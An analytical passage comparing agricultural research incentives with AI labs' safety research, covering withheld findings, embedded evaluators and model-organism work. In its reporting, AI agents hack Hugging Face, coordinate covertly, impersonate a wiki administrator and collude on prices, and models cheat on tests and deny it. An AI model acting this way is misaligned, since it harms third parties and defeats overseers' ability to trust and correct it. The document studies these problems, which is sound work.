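Together these subjects made up about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on influence covered addiction or users who form relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful requests and answers in their products.

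The universities wrote about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the companies did. They wrote about six times as many on medicine and nearly seven times as many on misinformation, but only 1.2 times as many on accuracy. This fits the prediction that labs will work on faults that customers notice. But the counts are small, so a few more company papers would change some of these ratios a lot.

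The gap between 4% and 6% is also narrow. If commercial incentives were the main reason for neglect, universities should have done much more of this work than companies. Strauss and colleagues think concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, has drawn both companies and universities toward studying the model itself. They also point out that only the companies can see the conversations, incident reports and internal measurements that outsiders would need to study how large numbers of people use a chatbot. Agronomists, by contrast, can plant trials in public fields without a company's help.

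The keyword search was fairly crude. The medical search used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician," so it could miss a paper on diagnosis that used neither in its title or abstract. Strauss and colleagues are inconsistent about which OpenAI model sorted the papers, which makes the work harder to repeat. The collection also lacks the final version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

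Counting papers also misses research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports in which labs describe a new model and their tests of it. They mention Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyzes conversations while protecting privacy, but object that it covered only users of Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build on its models.

In agriculture, a count of papers would badly understate companies' research. King and colleagues cite a count showing that, from 1981 to 1999, scientists at 110 universities wrote nearly 200,000 articles in agricultural journals, while scientists at 200 leading research firms wrote fewer than 6,000. Yet companies were doing about half of American agricultural research at the time. The figures for AI are therefore better evidence of what the public can learn from labs than of what labs study. They still matter, because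 a hospital can't use findings that a lab doesn't share.

### Insect resistance and the refuge rule

Agronomists also study problems that no farmer can solve alone. Since 1996 companies have sold maize and cotton with genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. The genes make the plants produce proteins that kill certain insects. The insects can evolve resistance and spread it when they fly to other farms.

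Farmers can slow the spread of resistance by planting some of their land, called a refuge, with ordinary maize. Suppose that one in a thousand copies of a gene in the insect population gives resistance, and that an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on Bt maize. Then only one insect in a million has both. If every field were Bt maize, these survivors could mate only with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant. A refuge supplies many ordinary insects for them to mate with. The offspring then usually have one resistant copy, and the Bt maize kills them.

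If q is the share of gene copies that are resistant and a fifth of the land is refuge, the share in the next generation is

q′ = (0.2q + 0.8q²)/(0.2 + 0.8q²) ≈ q + 4q²

If q is 0.001, it rises only to 0.001004 in one generation, so resistance takes about 250 generations to become common. A refuge of 5% changes the last term to 19q² and cuts the time to about 50 generations. The calculation assumes that insects from both kinds of field mix freely and that Bt maize kills every insect with only one copy of the resistance gene.

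A farmer who plants a refuge loses some of the crop to insects, while most of the benefit goes to other farms and later years. Similarly, if rivals sell maize with the same or a similar protein, a seed company that persuades its customers to plant refuges protects its rivals' products too. It also sells less of its most expensive seed. A company that owned the only such protein would have more reason to protect it, at least until its patent ran out.

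The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made refuges a condition of selling Bt crops. In most of the Midwest, maize farmers originally had to plant at least 20% of their maize area with non-Bt maize. Seed companies jointly surveyed growers to see whether they complied, and by 2008 roughly a quarter were planting too little refuge. From 2010 companies began selling bags with ordinary seed already mixed in. This built the advice into the product, so farmers could no longer ignore it. But insects can crawl between Bt and ordinary plants in a mixed field and get a weak dose, which may help resistance develop.

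Refuges have worked unevenly. In 2009, scientists found resistant rootworms (beetle larvae that eat maize roots) in Iowa fields where farmers had grown the same type of Bt maize for at least three years in a row. This maize produced too little toxin to kill nearly all the larvae. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, stayed susceptible in Arizona for more than a decade, and American growers later eradicated it with the help of Bt cotton and releases of sterile moths. In India, where few farmers planted refuges, the pest became resistant within about eight years. The two countries also differed in climate and farming, so refuges may not be the whole explanation.

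One farm's use of a product can also benefit other farms. *Areawide Suppression of European Corn Borer with Bt Maize Reaps Savings to Non-Bt Maize Growers* (Hutchison et al., 2010) estimated that Bt maize saved growers in five states about $6.8 billion over 14 years. About $4.3 billion of this went to growers of ordinary maize, who had paid nothing for the technology but benefited because there were fewer insects everywhere.

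### The maize blight of 1970

American maize growers suffered a different kind of shared loss in 1970. To make hybrid seed, companies employed crews to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off the mother plants. Breeders then found that maize with Texas cytoplasm produced no fertile pollen. This saved so much labor that about 85% of American maize had this cytoplasm by 1970.

The trait passed from the mother plant to every hybrid, whichever company sold it, and made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop, worth roughly $1 billion, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that maize with this trait was unusually susceptible to the disease.

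If a company with a fifth of the market had heeded the warning and gone back to pulling tassels, it would have paid crews every summer and cut the vulnerable share of the crop only from 85% to about 68%. That would have done little to prevent an epidemic. The company could have sold a lot of resistant seed once the blight arrived, but it could not have known when that would happen, and its rivals returned to the old method within about two years.

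Companies also suffered less from a failure they shared with their rivals. A farmer whose maize died could not easily switch to another seed company, since most had sold the same trait. Farmers bore much of the loss, and buyers of maize paid higher prices. Research into the weakness would have helped every company and grower, so no single company had much reason to fund it.

### Harm that arises between AI systems

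AI models from different firms can also share weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, more often than they would by chance. A bank that uses one firm's model to check another's may therefore get less protection than it expects. In 2023 other researchers found strings of text that made freely available models answer harmful requests, and some of these strings also worked on commercial models from several labs.

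The tests can become less effective with use, as pesticides do. When researchers publish a set of questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes high scores less informative. A lab that carefully keeps the questions out of its training data protects the test for everyone, but its model may score worse than a rival's. Like a farmer who plants a refuge, the lab makes a sacrifice that mostly benefits others.

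Other harms appear only when systems interact, so testing one system alone would miss them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

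Financial markets have already had this kind of problem. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs at many firms reacted to one another. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because the records were spread across many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 they ordered the industry to build a single record of trades.

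An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can coordinate in ways their developer did not intend. Over several days, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in unsanctioned communication, although each ran in a separate environment. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to the copy of their report at beSpacific (2026).

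All the agents in that case belonged to one company, which could give the investigators access to its records. If agents from four companies had caused the damage, each company would have held only part of the evidence, and each could have argued that its agents were harmless alone. A lab has good reason to study how its own agents behave in groups, because it sells them and is responsible for them. It has less reason to study how they behave among rivals' agents, because the rivals would share the benefit and the lab would need their help to run realistic tests.

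Philanthropy has paid for some of the early work on this problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, began in 2021 with a $15 million donation. Its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can cause harm. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

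Labs have contributed too. In 2021 Google DeepMind released Melting Pot, which tests how agents behave with unfamiliar partners, and its researchers have since written about markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Shopping and negotiating agents have to deal with other firms' agents, so labs that want to sell them will probably fund research that makes those deals succeed. But customers will not pay labs to prevent a crash that the labs' agents cause jointly with others, or collusion that raises prices for everyone else.

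### Joint research and antitrust law

Labs could share the cost of such research, as growers do through levies, but antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, makes them cautious. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

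The suit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, and joint research is easier to defend in court. Under a 1984 law, American courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. Companies that notify the government of a venture also avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed that year to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Fear of lawsuits therefore can't fully explain a lack of joint research, though it may make lawyers slower to approve such projects.

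The legal risk grows when labs move from sharing findings to acting on them together. Labs can probably share methods for testing groups of agents at fairly low legal risk. If the tests showed that certain agents were dangerous together, an agreement to delay or limit those agents would look much more like the conduct the subscribers allege. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Seed companies did not need an exemption to limit Bt planting, because the EPA imposed the refuge rule on all of them.

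## Findings that would cost the seller

A seed company earns nothing from a study of crop rotation, but it usually isn't harmed if a university does one. A study which finds that farmers could do without one of the company's products would leave the company worse off, even if the study cost nothing to run, so the company may try to stop others from doing it.

### Why the loss is private

In the model of the firm's decision, the loss L is most obviously lost sales. A true result can also lead a regulator to restrict the product, or help an injured customer prove in court that the company knew about a danger.

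Suppose farmers plant 10 million acres with soybean seed coated in insecticide. They pay an extra $8 an acre for the coating, of which $3 is the manufacturer's profit. A $1 million trial would show that the coating does nothing on six million of those acres. Farmers there would stop buying it and save $48 million a year, while the manufacturer would lose $18 million a year in profit. That $18 million is a transfer from the manufacturer to the farmers. The other $30 million is a gain to society, because it had been spent on making coating that did no good.

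Neglect of this kind is harder to fix than neglect caused by a low s. When a firm can't charge for a result, a government or charity can pay for the research, and the firm has little reason to object. But a firm has a reason to prevent research if the result would cost it $18 million a year, and it may succeed if researchers need its permission, data or product.

Firms rarely know a result in advance. Let p be the chance of a bad result and G the firm's gain from publicizing a good one. If the result comes quickly, a firm that must publish whatever it finds will run the study only if

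(1 − p)·G − p·L − C > 0

If p is one half, G is $10 million, L is $18 million and C is $1 million, the firm expects to lose $5 million by testing, so it doesn't test. If it can keep a bad result secret, the p·L term drops out and it expects to gain $4 million. Secrecy can therefore lead firms to run more tests, but the results they publish will look better than the full set. The firm can also use a bad result privately to fix the fault before customers find it.

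AI labs may be able to benefit from hiding bad results, because they run many tests that outsiders never hear about. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can benefit a seller if buyers can't tell whether the seller has any information. AI labs are closer to this case than to the one Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed in 1981, in which buyers know the seller has tested the product and take silence as bad news. Sellers with fairly good results then publish to set themselves apart, sellers with mediocre results follow, and only the worst stay silent.

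### Research that helps farmers buy less

In 2014 the EPA concluded that coating soybean seed with neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, gave growers little or no overall benefit in most situations. Bayer, Syngenta and Valent, which sold the insecticides, had paid a consultancy for studies that found considerable benefits. In *Neonicotinoid seed treatments of soybean provide negligible benefits to US farmers* (Mourtzinis et al., 2019), university scientists later combined 194 field trials from 14 states. The sellers did fund research, so L did not stop all work on the question, but the finding that most farmers could save money by not buying the coatings came from public researchers.

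Indonesia subsidized insecticides for rice growers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet the brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice, kept destroying crops. Public scientists found that spraying made the outbreaks worse because it killed the spiders and other predators that eat planthoppers. No insecticide manufacturer could have expected to profit from that research. In 1986 the president banned 57 insecticides for use on rice, and the government phased out subsidies that had cost it over $100 million a year. Rice harvests continued to grow.

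Money from sellers may also affect what researchers report. *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016) examined 672 papers on how well insect-resistant Bt crops work and for how long. About 40% had a conflict of interest, such as an author employed or funded by a company that sold the crops. These papers reached conclusions favorable to the company about 50% more often than the others. This doesn't prove bias, because companies may choose to fund studies of their better products or easier questions. But a farmer who read only those papers would still get too favorable a view of the crops.

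### Public variety trials

Farmers also need to know whose seed is best, and a seller can't credibly tell them. Public trials solve this by growing rival varieties side by side and publishing all the yields. In Iowa, growers and the state college began a corn yield test in 1920. A hybrid bred by Henry A. Wallace, then a farm journalist, won a gold medal in the 1924 test. In 1926 Wallace founded the company that became Pioneer Hi-Bred. A fair comparison can help a new firm with a good product, though firms with worse products lose sales.

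State universities still run variety trials, usually charging companies a fee for each variety they enter. Entry is generally voluntary, so a company can keep a weak variety out. Britain and the European Union require a new wheat variety to pass official trials of its value before anyone can sell it. In Australia, growers' levies help pay for a national system of trials, so the companies being tested pay less of the cost.

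Researchers can also use trial records to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the trials began. Alston and Venner, for example, used them to test whether certificates under the 1970 act meant better wheat. A breeder who used a certificate to market seed would have had little interest in paying for that comparison.

### Seed licences that barred research

Patents made it easier for companies to block research. Farmers who bought genetically modified seed had to sign an agreement that usually forbade using the seed for research, and American patent law has only a very narrow exception for experiments. The rights that raised s by letting companies stop farmers from replanting also let companies stop scientists from testing their products or comparing them with a rival's.

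In February 2009, two dozen insect scientists at public institutions in 17 maize-growing states complained to the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about GM crops, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010). The questions included how well the seed worked, how it affected insects and how farmers could keep pests from becoming resistant. The EPA was relying on advice about resistance to set its refuge rule, so the companies' restrictions on research weakened regulation as well as science.

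The scientists had to ask seed companies for permission, and the companies sometimes refused or insisted on reviewing the findings before publication, according to *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*, the Cornucopia Institute's copy of a newspaper report. Elson Shields of Cornell University, the scientists' spokesman, objected that companies judged how "friendly" or "hostile" a scientist was before deciding. Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* reports that most of the others stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals. They did not oppose genetic engineering, and many needed the companies' help to do their own work.

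Later that year the American Seed Trade Association negotiated principles that gave university scientists more independence. Companies accepted that these scientists could study seed already on sale without seeking approval for each experiment, normally under a general licence between the company and the university, and could publish the results. The principles were voluntary and did not give access to seed still in development. Companies also kept control over breeding with their seed and analyzing its genetic makeup. Resilience reported in May 2010 that Monsanto and others had made concessions, but that researchers still found them reluctant to allow independent analysis.

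The companies gave way fairly quickly after the complaint became public. Letting outsiders study seed already on sale threatened few secrets, since rivals could buy it too. Access to unreleased seed would have revealed more about the companies' plans and let outsiders find faults before the companies had decided what to do about them.

### What labs are likely to avoid

A lab has strong reasons to test its own models, because a fault it finds before release costs much less than one that customers find later. The economic model therefore predicts that labs will run many evaluations but be less willing to run or publish three kinds of study.

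Private labs have little reason to design a test their model might fail badly if failing would require them to delay its release. They can choose an easier test, set the passing score after seeing the results, or keep the test and its results internal. They are also likely to do few comparisons with rivals, since only one of five labs can come first. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models in 2025, but a lab can generally advertise the tests it wins and leave out the rest.

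Studies of harm to users are the third kind. If a lab found that heavy use of its chatbot made lonely people lonelier, it could lose some of its most regular customers and give lawyers evidence against it. OpenAI is a partial exception. In March 2025 it published work with MIT that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. That October it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning. By then parents had sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and a lab loses less by reporting a harm that is already public. It can also use the report to show that its newer model does better, as OpenAI did.

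When outsiders can find no study of a danger, the research may not exist, a lab may have done it without publishing, or outsiders may lack the access to do it themselves. Paying for more research helps with the first problem, but for the other two a funder also needs a way to make labs publish their results or give outsiders access.

An unpublished study doesn't prove that a lab is hiding bad news. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, list other reasons not to publish. A safety method may also make models more capable and so help competitors, publication may help attackers or foreign governments, and writing a paper takes work. Some of these reasons protect the value of the research, so they come under s rather than L, but outsiders can't distinguish that kind of secrecy from hiding bad news.

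Labs can restrict outside research much as seed companies did. The labs' terms of use let them suspend accounts, and a researcher who tests safeguards by asking for harmful material can look like someone who wants it. In 2024, several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or sue people doing good-faith safety research.

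### Findings that companies withheld or delayed

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers, including a six-month embargo on some generative AI work. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release findings that rivals could exploit or that made its Gemini model look bad beside others. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind answered that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the staff were right, both s and L were affecting what the public could read.

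That December, *Wired* reported that people it spoke to thought OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left in September after telling colleagues that his team was moving from real research toward advocacy. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now lists him among its staff. OpenAI pointed out that it had appointed a chief economist and widened the scope of the work. In an internal message, a senior executive wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer of AI it also had to find solutions.

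In September 2025, current and former employees of Meta, which develops AI models as well as social networks, told Congress that the company's lawyers had suppressed research on dangers to children in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative pieced together from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business since 2022. The alleged motive, fear of liability for harm to users, would apply equally to chatbots.

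Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Some impersonated one of the wiki's administrators. The episode became public in early September 2026, but Moody thinks OpenAI had known about it for many months. An earlier account could have warned other labs and website owners.

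The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report differed in emphasis. Anthropic wrote in the public version, released in August 2026, that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. But the private version also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

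METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models in July had crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The public learned of the disagreement because Anthropic had let METR read the private version of the report.

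Most of the allegations in these cases come from former staff, anonymous sources or outside critics, and the companies dispute some of them. The cases mainly show gaps in publication. They can't show how often labs decide not to start research, because research that was never started leaves no document for a journalist or evaluator to find.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while the lab is still training it or using it internally. The danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge by questioning the model. Apollo points out that the behavior behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose long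 before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it.

In September 2026, after details of that attack became public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

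OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire is examining models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

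The terms differ in ways that affect unwelcome findings. The table covers the arrangements with the clearest terms, along with a public tracker of safety tests that the startup Gray Swan launched on December 1. The terms come from EconoTimes, Mowshowitz, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the evaluator may publish | What the lab may remove |
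|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Its findings, with no veto by Anthropic | Information in preset categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI provides computing and tools | Two reports, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
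| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information, on request |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan, a private company | Every result, by its own rule | Nothing under the published rules |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check much of its reasoning. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*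 (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgments, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

Giving an evaluator access can also help a lab. METR found Anthropic's own evidence in an earlier report on automated research too weak, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that basis alone, but other evidence led it to agree (METR (2026)). A favorable verdict of this kind adds to a lab's credibility. Labs that expect a bad verdict have reason to refuse access, so as long as access is voluntary, those that most need inspection may be the last to allow it.

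OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

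Some of the safeguards go beyond what the crop scientists had in 2009. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the limits of Apollo's work as an essential condition. These rights make it harder for a lab to pass off silence as a clean result, which is the problem Dye described.

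Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when the companies they evaluate don't pay them. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties could not audit a client. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, so Anthropic's comparison of evaluators to bank examiners is accurate about where they work but not about their authority.

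### Comparisons that no lab controls

METR's access at Anthropic helps outsiders learn what one lab knows, but it doesn't show a customer whether another lab's model is safer. Some organizations have begun to make comparisons. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. A Chinese account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), reports that attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single exercise earlier that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

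Gray Swan's tracker is closer to a public variety trial. The company runs new models through its own tests, which now include 17 benchmarks, and has published reports on 78 models. It keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. On a test of cheating at ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A lab that scored near the bottom would not have paid to advertise these figures.

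OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in the British tests and less in Gray Swan's best results. The models in Gray Swan's results were newer and the tasks were different, so both findings can be right. Agronomists deal with the same problem by testing wheat varieties at many sites over several years, because a variety that does best in one field may do badly in another.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI security and labs have used its tests on their models. A private tracker that depended on the labs' business could come under pressure to soften its results or stop publishing them. The British institute doesn't need the labs as customers, but it needs their cooperation to test anything they have not released.

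Comparisons of released models can't reveal much about what happens during training, and evaluators inside the labs concentrate on dangerous or deceptive model behavior. Harm to users gets less attention in both kinds of work. Gray Swan does test for dark patterns, which are tricks that push people toward choices against their interests, and for needlessly long output, which can raise a customer's bill. But to learn whether months of chatbot use leave teenagers lonelier, researchers would have to follow the teenagers, preferably with usage records that only the labs hold.

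## How well the predictions match what AI labs have done

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted which kinds of safety research AI labs would neglect. They used what labs had already published and what a lab would gain from each kind of work, not evidence from crops. Labs have since published two more years of research, which can be used to check both that forecast and the predictions from crop research.

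### A forecast from 2024

The forecast starts from a count of papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers cover how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or allow large-scale misuse. The count excludes work on fixing systems already in use. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites, and searched a large preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the one category that fitted best.

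| Area of research | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgments | 31 | 39% | No sharp fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No sharp fall |
| Robustness: acceptable behavior on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | No sharp fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No sharp fall |
| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
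| Honest AI: models that report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Test models that researchers deliberately make misaligned | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Control: limiting the harm that even a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

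Since labs don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for labs to do research in each area. Research can improve a lab's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. In the model of the firm's decision, usefulness corresponds to the earnings, s·W, and damage to reputation is part of the loss, L. That model has no term for regulation, which can make a lab do research that earns it nothing.

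They expected labs to keep neglecting safety by design because it is slow, speculative and unlikely to improve current products. They expected the same of multi-agent safety because it may be unclear whom to blame when systems from several developers cause harm together, so no single lab faces much pressure. They also expected labs to neglect research that involves building models to misbehave, because such a model could alarm the public, encourage new rules and help people who sue the company. These reasons resemble the delay, spillovers and unwelcome findings that explain neglect in crop research, so checking the forecast also tests whether those causes apply to AI.

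The study's count of papers is rough. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability work. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had not turned up in either search. Another reader asked why control was not among the areas likely to be neglected, since labs had published nothing on it and the study found few incentives for them to work on it. Delaney and colleagues had reasoned that labs would take up control if outsiders first showed that it worked.

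### Models built to misbehave

Labs have not neglected research on deliberately misaligned test models, which are called model organisms after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists 56 entries from January 2025 to July 2026, including a few announcements. At least eight describe work with models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal, a tendency to lie or some other fault. This isn't directly comparable with the 2024 study's count of one paper in 80, because that study gave each paper a single label, and some of these entries could also count as interpretability or honest AI. But the increase is too large for labeling to explain all of it.

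In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues used a small misaligned model to look for gaps in how developers screen training data (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). In related research, OpenAI trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). The harmful effects tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason, and documents about well-behaved AI also made little difference. OpenAI published these negative results hoping others would take up the question.

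The forecast probably failed because test models are useful to the labs. Anthropic audits its models for hidden faults before release, and it can check whether the audits work only by trying them on models whose faults it already knows. In January 2026 it published a test of whether its audits could catch models that it had trained to sabotage the company. Such research can also be quick and cheap, since a small model is often enough. The risk to reputation may have been smaller than Delaney and colleagues feared, because a fault that researchers put into a test model is not evidence of a fault in the model on sale.

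The crop evidence gave no clear prediction here, because it suggests both that labs will pay for research they can immediately apply to their own models and that they will avoid producing evidence against themselves. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect either effect to be stronger. Delaney and colleagues also hedged their prediction, since Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the method and might continue using it even against the company's commercial interest.

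*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as safety research, and only five of those as work on model organisms. Taken alone, these counts would suggest that the forecast was correct, but they leave out blog posts and reports, where labs publish much of this work.

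### Groups of agents

All three labs have taken up multi-agent safety since 2024. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argued that AI with general abilities might first emerge from many limited agents working together, and that safety researchers had concentrated on single systems. It proposed letting agents trade inside a closed or partly closed virtual economy with market rules, audits and reputation records for each agent. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that teams of agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents.

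OpenAI's motive is easy to see. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists the July attack on Hugging Face as one of three prominent recent incidents involving groups of agents. In August, OpenAI announced new training to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

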